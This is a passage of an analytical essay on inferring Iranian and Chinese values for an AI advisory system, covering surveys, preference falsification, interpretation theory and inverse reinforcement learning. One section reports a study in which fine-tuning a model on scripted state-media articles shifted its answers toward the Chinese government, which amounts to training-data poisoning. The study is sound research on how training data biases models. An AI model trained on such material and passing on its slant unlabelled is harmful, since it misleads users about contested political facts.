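The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of the answers into two scores for each country. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and national pride, to secular ones. The other runs from a concern with security to a concern with self-expression and tolerance. Together, the scores place each country at a point on a map, which gives engineers a convenient target for an AI system. But none of the ten questions is about war. The full questionnaire has a few that are, including whether the respondent would fight for the country, but none about letting food through a blockade. A system could therefore match Iran's position on the map exactly without reflecting Iranian views on sieges.

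National teams can also leave questions out, and the data file marks these as "not asked". Sometimes the common questionnaire has no question on something that matters a lot locally. Nicholson and Huang (2022) point out in *Making the List* that 94.6% of Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey in 2018 expressed trust in the national government, but the survey did not cover local government. The Asian Barometer, a regional survey, covered both in 2015 and found that 86.7% trusted the national government and 63.7% trusted local government. A designer who used only the World Values Survey would build a system that represents Chinese people as trusting authority almost unanimously, and would miss the distinction many of them make between national and local government.

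The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, which Mohammad Atari, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues published in 2023, is more directly about morality. It has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Proportionality here means that people should get what they have earned, not the rule in just war theory. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from one to five, and the score for a foundation is the average of its six answers. Atari and colleagues tested the questionnaire in 19 populations, which did not include China or Iran.

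A country may also have a value that doesn't match any of the questionnaire's moral foundations. In 2020, Atari, Jesse Graham and Morteza Dehghani used the earlier version in Iran and identified a group of values that Iranians call *qeirat*, a protective sense of honour that covers female relatives, the wider family and the country. An American adviser would probably want to know about *qeirat* before recommending that the navy board Iranian ships, but it would appear on the standard questionnaire only as somewhat higher scores for loyalty or purity.

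### When equal scores hide unequal values

Even where two countries answered the same questions, their scores may not be comparable. Survey statisticians often write a person's answer as

x = τ + λv + e,

where v is how strongly the person holds the value, λ is how much the answer rises as v rises, τ is the level at which answers start, and e is chance. Wording, translation and manners all affect τ and λ.

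Suppose an American and an Iranian respect authority equally, with v = 2, and λ is 0.5 in both languages. Suppose also that τ is 2 in English but 3 in Persian, because the translated phrase sounds like ordinary politeness. Leaving chance aside, the American answers 3 and the Iranian answers 4. The designer concludes that Iranians are more deferential, but the whole difference comes from the translation.

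This cannot happen if a survey has measurement invariance, which statisticians test in stages. Configural invariance means that the same questions group together in both countries. Metric invariance means that λ is also equal, which lets a researcher compare how a value relates to something else, such as age. Comparing national averages requires scalar invariance, where τ is equal too. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods found in 2016 that the World Values Survey's main value scores lacked even the first two outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites this as a reason to use the European Social Survey instead, whose short questionnaire on personal values does better on these tests. However, that survey covers only Europe and Israel, so it can't be used to study Iran or China.

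### What people will not tell a pollster

Respondents may also lie. Preference falsification means stating a view one does not hold, in public or to a pollster, usually from fear or social pressure. When people hide their discontent, others who share it think they are alone. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why revolutions such as Iran's in 1979 surprise almost everybody, including the people who take part.

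Researchers try to get round this with a list experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they want to know how many people support a government. They divide respondents at random into two groups. The control group sees three harmless statements, such as "I like football", and each person reports only how many of them are true. The average is 2.0. The treatment group sees the same three statements plus "I support the government", and its average is 2.6. Because chance alone separated the groups, the extra statement must account for the difference:

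2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6, or 60% support.

Suppose 90% of people say they support the government when an interviewer asks them directly, but the estimate is 60% when people say only how many statements on a list they agree with. Then 30 percentage points of the support stated directly are falsified. The list method doesn't reveal anyone's personal opinion, because a count of two does not show which two statements the person meant.

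The protection fails for anyone who agrees with every statement or with none, so researchers choose harmless items that few people would accept or reject as a full set. The method is also imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of counts, the estimate could easily be off by seven percentage points either way, compared with about two if all 2,000 were asked directly.

Nicholson and Huang ran list experiments online with 1,602 people in China in spring 2018, just after the government abolished the presidential term limit. In the experiment on trust, the harmless items on the list were neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. They compare their results with those of the political scientist Wenfang Tang, who had put a list experiment into the Chinese part of the World Values Survey. Another team surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and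 about 2,000 more that November, with questions that came closer to measuring support for the Communist Party itself.

| Year | What respondents endorsed | Asked directly | By list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| 2018 | Trust in the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| 2018 | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
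| 2018 | Ending the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 |
| 2020 | Xi Jinping's leadership | about 94% | 65–70% | nearly 30 |
| 2020 | China's system of government as the best | about 86% | just over 50% | about 35 |

The gap clearly depends on the question, and probably on the setting. Tang's interviewers worked face to face, where some respondents count on their fingers, and some of his harmless statements described habits that others could check. The later surveys were more anonymous, but their samples came from internet users. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018), which also used list experiments, estimated Chinese self-censorship at 16 to 22 percentage points. In the 2020 surveys, 8% of people said when asked directly that fear kept them from protesting, while the list experiment put the share at nearly 40%.

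Fear may not explain the whole gap between polls and list experiments. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues found that list experiments made the Russian president look 10 to 20 points less popular than polls did. They then ran placebo experiments, which use items that people have little reason to lie about, and concluded that the list method was probably lowering the estimates artificially. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) found that people in many authoritarian states skip questions about their government no more often than people in democracies do. However, the rate is higher where no one can compete for the top office, and a low rate does not rule out fear, because a frightened person may find it safer to praise the government than to refuse to answer.

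Nicholson and Huang found that people who habitually adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. The researchers take this as a sign that trusting the government is partly a social norm. If so, some of the apparent falsification is itself evidence of a value, since the respondent thinks it improper to criticise the government to a stranger.

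In most cases, the list experiments still find majority support for the Chinese government, but not the near-unanimity of the direct polls. Answers to direct questions may still be the better guide to what Chinese citizens would say publicly in the first week of a naval clash, because people would face the same pressures. But those answers would be a poor guide to how long people would tolerate a war that was going badly.

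### How religious is Iran?

The choice of survey method matters even more in Iran. The World Values Survey found in 2020 that 96.6% of Iranians were Muslim, according to *Religion in Iran*, an encyclopaedia article. The same year, the Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research foundation based in the Netherlands, found that 32% identified as Shi'i and 5% as Sunni. Another 22% chose "none" and 9% called themselves atheists.

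*Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion* (Maleki and Tamimi Arab, 2020) describes how GAMAAN surveyed Iranians. The researchers shared a link to an anonymous questionnaire on Telegram, Instagram, WhatsApp and other networks, and recipients passed it on. More than 50,000 people answered in June 2020. The researchers then removed people abroad, people under 20 and forms with contradictory answers, which left 39,981 responses.

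These people differed from the literate adults they were supposed to represent. In the sample, 85.4% had a degree, compared with 27.7% of the target population. Only 3.5% lived in rural areas, compared with 21.2%, and 68% were men. The researchers corrected for this by weighting, which gives more influence to answers from under-represented groups. To correct for education alone, a person without a degree had to count about fifteen times as much as a graduate. Such uneven weights reduce precision, and the researchers estimate that their 39,981 answers give about as much precision as 1,911 from a balanced sample.

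Weighting can correct the share of villagers in a sample, but it cannot make the villagers who answered typical of those who didn't. A villager who opens an online questionnaire about religion may well be less devout than the neighbours. Maleki and Tamimi Arab acknowledge this problem. They also posted the survey link in pro-government Shi'i networks and weighted by 2017 vote. More recently, GAMAAN has sampled at random among users of Psiphon, a tool for getting round internet censorship. GAMAAN estimates that around 80% of the population uses the internet and that about 90% of those users have such tools. Sampling this way avoids relying on friends to forward the link, but people still choose whether to answer.

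A designer should not take every anonymous survey answer literally. Eight per cent of GAMAAN's weighted sample identified as followers of Zoroastrianism, the religion of pre-Islamic Iran. That would be nearly four million people, while the 2011 census counted about 25,000. *Survey Zoroastrians* (Stausberg, Tamimi Arab and Maleki, 2023) argues that most of them were expressing an identity they aspired to, tied to nationalism and Iran's ancient heritage. Their answers can't be used to count worshippers, but they are some evidence of national pride and discontent with the official religion.

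Some evidence also supports conventional polling. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM) has surveyed Iranians regularly since 2014, mostly by calling about 1,000 randomly chosen landlines across all 31 provinces. CISSM's *Methodological Note to “Trump's Regime Change Fantasies Never Stood a Chance”* (2026) reports a test of whether respondents just repeat the official line. In three surveys in 2019, no more than 5.7% of respondents gave answers fully consistent with the government's positions.

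This shows that Iranians will disagree with their government on the telephone, but not that they will do so on the most dangerous subjects. Someone who complains about prices can still lie about their religious beliefs. CISSM also notes that its results on major issues in 2021 came within four points of a Gallup poll. But Gallup used similar methods, so fear of answering honestly by telephone would have distorted both polls in the same direction. Telephone polls and GAMAAN's surveys still differ widely on some political questions. Before the 2021 presidential election, the share of people who intended to vote was 24 points higher in the telephone poll than in GAMAAN's, according to Iran International. About half of the telephone respondents trusted state television most of the time, compared with only 14% of GAMAAN's.

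The Iranian government has provided an unexpected check on GAMAAN's findings. *The Fire Next Time* describes a survey of Iranians' values in late 2023, for which interviewers from the Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance questioned 15,878 people face to face. The results were classified, but someone leaked a chapter on religion to BBC Persian. Alfoneh, in *Official Government Poll*, reports that 72.9% agreed that religion must be separated from the state, up from 30.7% in 2015. GAMAAN, whose respondents typed their answers anonymously, had similarly found 68% in favour of keeping religious rules out of legislation.

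The ministry's and GAMAAN's surveys gave different results on personal faith and the compulsory headscarf. Only 10% called themselves nonreligious in the ministry's survey, whereas about half of GAMAAN's respondents across several surveys chose labels such as "atheist", "none" or "spiritual", according to *The secular-religious divide in Iran*. In GAMAAN's 2020 survey, 72% opposed the compulsory headscarf. In the ministry's poll three years later, 45% disagreed that all women must wear it and 41% agreed.

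Fear could explain much of this, since leaving Islam can carry severe penalties in Iran. The word "Muslim" may also cover people who never pray but come from Muslim families, and 78% of GAMAAN's own sample believed in God. A designer can therefore be fairly confident that most Iranians want religion out of government, but much less confident about how many are believers.

The ministry's survey also affects the argument over Khamenei's nuclear fatwa, because 47% of respondents followed no jurist. The fatwa could have bound officials without having religious authority over nearly half of the public.

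### How much nationality explains

A national average can be accurate and still describe few of the people in the country. Statisticians measure this by dividing the variation in a value into differences between countries and differences among people within them:

share explained by country = between ÷ (between + within).

In an invented example, national averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, and individuals within each country have a standard deviation of 3 points around their national average. The variances are 1 and 9, so nationality explains 10% of the total variance. If one country's average is 1 point above the overall mean and another's is 1 point below, a randomly chosen person from the lower-scoring country will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other nearly a third of the time.

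Researchers disagree about how much values really differ between countries. Wightman and colleagues cite both sides. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues argue that nations matter more as cultural units than demographic groups or shared religions do.

Their own study used answers from 50,116 people in 30 countries to 47 questions about values and opinions. They calculated how closely each person agreed with each of ten language models, then tested how well the person's country predicted that agreement. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics, including education, income and religion, together explained about as much or somewhat less. Even the best predictions using both left more than half of the variation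 unexplained. These percentages are about agreement with language models, so they are only indirect evidence about people's values.

When the researchers reweighted each country to have the same social mix, the differences between countries barely narrowed. Those differences therefore reflect more than who lives in each country, and a designer who ignored nationality would lose information. But on questions about abstract personal values, such as how much one cares about tradition or adventure, country explained much less for most of the models than it did on the full set of questions. Nationality seems to matter more for opinions on current issues, where people in one country share the same politicians and news.

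The study covers Europe and Israel, and its percentages may not carry over to Iran or China. Its lesson about averages probably applies there too, which is a problem for a system that has to predict a government. A sample of 1,499 Iranians is unlikely to include even one of the few dozen people who would decide how to answer a blockade. Those people are also unusual because they rose through institutions that reward particular beliefs. The survey is better evidence of what these decision-makers have to fear from the public than of what they think.

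### State media in the training text

Designers can use what officials and institutions publish as evidence of their views. Language models have already been trained on much of this writing, although perhaps nobody chose it for that purpose. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Chinese official writing gets into the models and how it affects them.

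Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They then searched for long passages from these texts in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, which is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate reached almost 24% for some keywords. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, because other people had copied the wording across the web, so filtering out official websites would miss most of the matches.

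The companies behind commercial models don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised 20-word phrases typical of state media. They supplied the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the model produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

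To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained Llama 2, a small model that anyone can download and modify. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates, and a third on a random selection of other Chinese web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The unscripted news and the web text had weaker effects. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country.

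The effect was strongest in Chinese, probably because a model draws more heavily on training text in the language of the question. The researchers therefore tested commercial chatbots by comparing their answers in two languages. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and showed them in unlabelled pairs to nine assistants. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked the answer from the Chinese question about half the time, as expected by chance. The same tendency appeared in other models and with questions that real users had asked.

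Patriotism could also explain this result, since people who write in Chinese may like China more even without the Publicity Department's influence. The researchers therefore compared 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local language made little difference or made the answers slightly more critical. If patriotism were the cause, the local language should have produced more favourable answers in countries with a free press, such as Denmark, as well as in those without one, such as Turkmenistan. The comparison is still a correlation, and only the experiment with the small model changed the training text directly. The researchers have since repeated the audits with current models and found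 the same pattern.

A planner who switches to Chinese to get "the Chinese view" will therefore get more of the Party's view, unlabeled. Switching back to English doesn't give her a neutral view either. Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world*, relaying the *New York Times*, describes a 2023 test by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who complained that ChatGPT gave biased commentary about China. The study measured how far the answers in the two languages differed, and cannot show which are closer to what people in China believe.

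The scripted articles are close to ideal for modelling how the Chinese government justifies itself, provided the designer knows which articles are scripted. Some material of this kind is now labelled. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has released WanJuan, a large collection that its makers designed to align with "mainstream Chinese values" and that is available in Arabic, Russian and several other languages. China also plans to become a leading exporter of data by 2028. A foreign engineer who trains a model on WanJuan would be using China's values as a Chinese institution wishes to present them.

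Iran was not among the 37 countries, and the Chinese result may not apply there. Iranian state media publish in Persian, but so do exile broadcasters and opposition groups abroad, so a model's Persian answers could lean toward either the government or its opponents.

### Specialists and exiles

Where surveys are missing, researchers turn to people who know the country. When Pew Research Center estimated the religious make-up of the world's countries, it relied partly on country experts' assessments for places such as Cuba and North Korea. Robinson's design team would also consist of experts.

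Experts have a poor record at forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. Specialists did little better on their own region than well-read experts from other fields, and simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, often beat both. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation. The Shah fled five months later. American analysts had few contacts in the religious opposition and paid little attention to the sermons circulating on cassette.

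But Tetlock's experts were predicting events, and someone who is bad at predicting coups can still be good at explaining what a word means. A specialist could warn a team that its Persian translation of "respect for authority" sounds like politeness, or that denying people water will remind Shi'is of Karbala. The team wouldn't learn this from a survey unless someone had already thought to ask. It makes sense to rely on specialists to identify which values and stories matter, and to use other sources to estimate how many people share them.

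Exiles often know more than foreign specialists, but they are not a representative sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in five people in a country rejects its government's ideology, and that these people are five times as likely to emigrate as the rest. They would make up 56% of the emigrants. An American team that interviewed emigrants at random would find a majority against the ideology that 80% of those at home accept or tolerate. In practice, the team would probably meet emigrants who speak good English and want to influence American policy, which would bias the sample further.

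Before the invasion of Iraq, the exiled writer Kanan Makiya told President Bush that Iraqis would greet American troops with sweets and flowers. He was probably sincere, and some Iraqis did welcome the Americans at first. But he had lived abroad for decades, and neither he nor his audience could count the Iraqis who felt otherwise. Scholars who still live in Tehran or Beijing have more recent knowledge, but they risk their jobs or their freedom if they share all of it with a foreign military project. A team would hear more opposition to the government than exists in the country as a whole if it consulted only exiles, and might hear less if it consulted only residents.

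## Inferring another people's values from what they do and say

Suppose an American team had honest survey answers, a complete record of Iran's conduct, and advisers from both Tehran and the diaspora. It would still have to work out which values lay behind the answers and the conduct. What people say and do depends on their values, but also on their beliefs, fears, habits and mistakes, and the team would see only the combined result. To separate the values from the rest, it would have to assume something about how Iranians think, and the easiest assumption is that they think the way the team does.

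### Mirror imaging

Intelligence analysts met this problem long before engineers did. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He thinks analysts resort to mirror imaging when they have gaps in their knowledge, assuming that a foreign government will do what the United States would do in its place.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes how American agencies found good evidence of a nuclear test site in South Africa in 1977. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed the evidence because a bomb made no sense to them when South Africa had no enemy on whom it could usefully drop one. South Africa went on to build six bombs. In 1998 American agencies failed to predict India's nuclear tests, and Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us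 mind-set".

According to Heuer, when a foreign government seems irrational, or seems to act against its own interests, the analyst has often projected American values onto it. A designer could use the same test on a model of Iran. If the designer repeatedly has to call Iranian decisions irrational to explain them, the model probably contains the wrong values. But governments do blunder, so the test can't be conclusive.

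More information may not help much. Heuer recounts an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers picked the facts they most wanted from a list of 88, such as the weight a horse would carry. They then predicted the results of 40 past races using 5, 10, 20 and 40 of those facts. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but they grew more confident with each addition. Heuer argues that an expert's judgment depends on a few factors and a mental model of how they fit together, and that extra detail rarely changes the model.

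Unlike handicappers, who find out which horse won, analysts get little feedback on their predictions. Even when an event they predicted occurs, they usually can't tell whether it happened for the reasons they gave. Likewise, a designer who attributes a value to Iran and then makes a correct forecast usually can't tell whether that value explains the outcome.

The analysts of 1977 assumed too much similarity between themselves and South Africa. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described almost the opposite mistake, in which American officials assumed too little similarity between themselves and Hanoi. During a truce in 1967, the officials took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as evidence that Hanoi still had aggressive intentions. The United States was also sending more troops and supplies at the time,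 but the officials did not consider that Hanoi could take this as evidence of aggressive American intentions.

### How Americans and Chinese misread each other

*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, retells the Vietnam case and reviews the psychological research on how Americans and Chinese people see each other, in which both mistakes appear.

In 2016, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues ran survey experiments in which American and Chinese respondents considered military confrontations set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. Both groups attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. The researchers also asked some respondents to think first about how the other side saw the situation. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more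 inclined to escalate because they took conciliation as a sign of weakness.

The experiment suggests that when a designer tells her team to imagine how Beijing sees things, the result depends on what the team already believes about Beijing. Abbe adds that American opinion of China has worsened since 2016, so Americans might now react more like the Chinese respondents.

In another study, Daniel Ames and colleagues asked Americans about military activity in the South China Sea. The respondents generally preferred de-escalation and thought that Chinese citizens preferred to escalate. Those who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese people shared their preference, while those who felt different relied on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate.

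Designers can also be misled by assuming that another people's values differ from their own. Shira Mor and colleagues asked American and British students to estimate the values of Chinese students, and the Westerners overestimated how collectivist the Chinese were. The two groups' values were quite similar. American adults made more accurate estimates when they first thought about what they shared with a Chinese student. A designer who responded to Heuer's warning by assuming difference would have built a worse model of those students. However, students are probably among the Chinese who most resemble their Western counterparts, and nobody has shown that the same exercise improves estimates of generals' values.

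The finding in Abbe's review that matters most for an Ethical Assistant is that Americans tend to attribute what someone does to that person's character or convictions, while East Asian observers give more weight to circumstances. Americans do this even when they know that a speaker was paid to argue for a position. Abbe thinks this habit contributed to the purge of the Baath Party in Iraq, because American officials took senior membership as proof of loyalty to Saddam Hussein. She sees the same risk with Chinese soldiers, some of whom join the Communist Party to get promoted.

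The evidence for a distinctly Chinese way of thinking is weaker than it looks from a list of such studies. In one experiment, participants moved objects on a grid at the request of a partner who couldn't see all of them. About 65% of the Americans moved the wrong object or had to ask what the partner meant, but only one Chinese participant did. However, a similar experiment with British and Taiwanese adults found the same biases in both groups, and a comparison of Americans and Chinese people on twelve cognitive tasks found very few differences. Abbe acknowledges that researchers are more likely to publish a difference than a similarity.

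### Translation without a dictionary

Philosophers have asked whether even a perfectly careful observer could avoid these mistakes. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit", and tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when people agree. But they would agree on the same occasions if the word meant "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". She could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but only after translating "the same", which takes more guesswork. Quine called her task radical translation, and concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still contradict each other.

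Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, extended the problem from meanings to beliefs. In one example, a ketch sails past and a companion admires the handsome "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller mast stands. The companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" to mean a ketch. The second explanation is more likely if he has good eyesight and a clear view.

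What people say depends on what they believe and on what they mean by their words, but a listener observes only what they say. She could work out the meaning if she knew the belief, or the belief if she knew the meaning, but at the start she knows neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The listener assumes that the speaker is mostly right about their surroundings, judging by what she herself believes, and looks for meanings that fit this assumption.

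Quine advised translators to suspect their translation if it makes people say startlingly false things. Davidson later defended a stronger version of this principle of charity. He thinks that if we want to understand people at all, "we must count them right in most matters."

An American team could start with existing Persian dictionaries, but something like the yawl problem remains for words that carry values, such as *maslahat*, the doctrine by which Khomeini allowed the state to suspend a religious rule. If the word means "expediency", he told his president in a letter that the government could set aside prayer when prayer was inconvenient. If it means "public interest", he said something that many American judges would recognise. The principle of charity would lead us to choose "public interest". An American who already considers Khomeini a cynic will prefer "expediency", and the letter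 can't prove either reading wrong.

### Whether charity makes everyone resemble the interpreter

An interpreter who counts other people right when they agree with her seems bound to find her own opinions wherever she looks. *A New Approach to Charity*, which is about judging other people's arguments, reports that critics have called this "the problem of cultural imperialism". Quine similarly said that when we translate, we are "bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own". He was discussing whether other languages divide the world into objects as English does, but the worry is at least as serious for values. A charitable American who heard a preacher compare a blockade with the thirst of Husayn at Karbala might record it as humanitarian concern, which would make the preacher sound reasonable but leave out most of what he said.

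Davidson replies that without broad agreement there is nothing to interpret. Suppose a man points at the harbour and speaks to an interpreter who assumes no agreement. If she allows that he might take the water for a mountain and the ships for animals, and might think that yesterday comes after tomorrow, she has no reason to give his words one meaning over another. She can't even attribute a bizarre belief to him, because she would need to understand his words to know which one he holds. An American and an Iranian can disagree about whether a blockade is lawful only because they agree about ports, ships, hunger and thousands of other things. Charity also allows for mistakes the interpreter can explain, so she need not assume that people know what they had no chance to learn.

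This is a good argument against the idea that a foreign people might be completely alien, but it helps less with the preacher. Thousands of shared beliefs about water and ships are compatible with almost any view of martyrdom, so an interpreter could judge Iranians to be right about most things and still get their most important values wrong. Davidson's paper is mainly about the sentences people hold true, and mentions their wishes and intentions only as something a fuller theory would cover. He extended the argument to values in a 1984 lecture, *Expressing Evaluations*. That extension is harder to accept, because people can agree about what hunger is and still disagree about which causes justify enduring it.

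The principle of charity also fails to pick out a single interpretation. The philosopher Piers Rawling notes that many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, will satisfy the principle and fit everything that people do.

In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed an amendment that philosophers call the principle of humanity. The interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that fit together as her own would in the other person's circumstances, whether or not she thinks they are correct. This lets her include Karbala in her explanation, because she can see how someone who has mourned Husayn every year since childhood would react to a siege. But she still judges what fits together by how her own mind works.

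### Winch and the poison oracle

Peter Winch had already objected to that kind of judgment in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964). His main example was the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had studied. To find out who had bewitched them, the Azande gave a chicken poison, asked a question, and took the bird's survival or death as the answer. They also believed that witchcraft was an inherited substance in the body. By European reasoning, one proven witch should make a whole clan witches. The Azande could follow this argument but didn't accept its conclusion.

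Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande tolerated a contradiction in their beliefs about witchcraft because they weren't interested in the theory of the subject. Winch thought that a European who insisted on the contradiction had misunderstood Zande witchcraft by treating it as a rival to science, when its place in Zande life was to help people deal with misfortune and with resentment between neighbours. He thought an outsider has to learn what the participants count as doing a practice well or badly. She may have to extend her own concepts to do this, because the nearest match in her own society could be the wrong one. Winch thought she had somewhere to start, because every society has to come to terms with birth, death and sexual relations.

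An engineer who entered Khamenei's fatwa against nuclear weapons as a rule with the value "true" would have found a contradiction as soon as an Iranian official described the conditions for abandoning it. Winch would have told her to ask how Iranians were using the ruling. They may have used it to forbid a weapon, to reassure foreigners, to let one man keep control of the decision, or for some mixture of these. A mixture would explain the conditions without any contradiction.

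This approach can be taken too far. An outsider who assumes that every apparent inconsistency has some role in the local way of life can never conclude that an official is confused or lying. The Azande are also an imperfect guide to Iran and China, whose jurists and theorists prize consistency, attack one another in print and have often read the Western literature. An Iranian lawyer who accused the government of contradicting its own fatwa would not be importing a European concern with consistency.

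### Values and errors in inverse reinforcement learning

Robinson wanted machine learning to extract a society's norms from its conduct. The closest technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each action in each situation, and the system learns the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Inverse reinforcement learning works from behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000, which assumed that the observed agent acted optimally. Given records of a navy that lets food ships through and turns back oil tankers, such an algorithm might infer that the navy values the passage of food more than the passage of oil.

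Since people don't act optimally, later researchers usually assumed that an agent is "noisily rational", which means that it chooses better options more often but not always. For a state that can either strike a city or spare it, the assumption is

P(spare) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the state values sparing the city than striking it, and β is how reliably it acts on its values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state spares the city in 73% of comparable cases. Then β × d is about 1. If β is 1, the state has a clear preference for sparing the city, with d equal to 1. If β is 10, the preference is ten times weaker and the state acts on it more reliably. And if β is −1, the state tends to do the opposite of what it wants, d is −1, and it would rather have destroyed the city. The data give the product of the two numbers and can't give either one separately.

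Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the trouble is general. They write

p(R) = π,

where R is the agent's reward function, π is its policy, meaning what it does in every possible situation, and p is its planner, meaning all the reasoning, good and bad, that leads from the values to the conduct. They grant the observer complete knowledge of π, far more than any intelligence agency will ever have. Even so, for any values one cares to name, some planner would turn them into exactly the observed conduct. The accounts below would all fit a state that spares cities.

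| What the state values | How it reasons |
|---|---|
| The lives of civilians | Sensibly, with some ordinary mistakes |
| The deaths of civilians | In exact reverse, so that it always acts as if it wanted the opposite |
| Nothing at all | It follows a fixed list of actions |
| Whatever it happens to do at each moment | Perfectly |

The sensible account is the one in which the state values civilian lives, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, doesn't support choosing it. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any account has to contain enough information to generate the state's actions. The account in which the state values nothing needs almost nothing more than that, so it is about as short as an account can be.

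The sensible account must also specify how much each bias distorts each decision. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers' values would have to include the size of that difference. The program for the bloodthirsty state that reasons in reverse is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

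Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, and they argue for this from what psychologists know about bias. All of the results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses a favourite theory in a single character. But the result about the reversed state requires only that a minus sign be short to write, and that result is enough to show that Occam's razor fails here.

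A system that knew the whole of π could forecast perfectly without needing to know which account was true. Nobody knows that much about Iran. Designers see a few dozen decisions, and they need an idea of the values behind them to predict the next one, which may come in unprecedented circumstances. A system that relied on those inferred values to advise on what Iran would accept could go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when an agent acts on a reward function inferred in this way, a loss at least half as large as the worst possible cannot be ruled out.

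### The assumptions that restore the inference

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because a few assumptions can rule out most of the absurd accounts. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them. A designer might assume that a state chooses what it prefers more often than not, which rules out the account in which it reasons in reverse. She might assume a particular bias, as Owain Evans and colleagues did when they inferred people's preferences by assuming that people plan short-sightedly or discount the future in a specific way. She might also treat later regret as a sign that an action was a mistake, or assume that most people want their children to live. She can then infer much of the rest from the data.

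These assumptions come from the designer. People often agree when they judge one another's motives and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. But the agreement is weaker between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. She found systematic differences and traced them to different ideas of what a person is. An account of someone's values therefore also reflects the culture of whoever produced it. Robinson makes the same point without mathematics in the remark about designers' beliefs.

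The research that Abbe reviews suggests that Americans tend to treat conduct as a sign of conviction. If so, an American designer will tend to attribute more of Iran's record to its values, and less to constraints, than a Chinese team would.

Asking Iranians to supply the assumptions about themselves is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the problem, because people's statements of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

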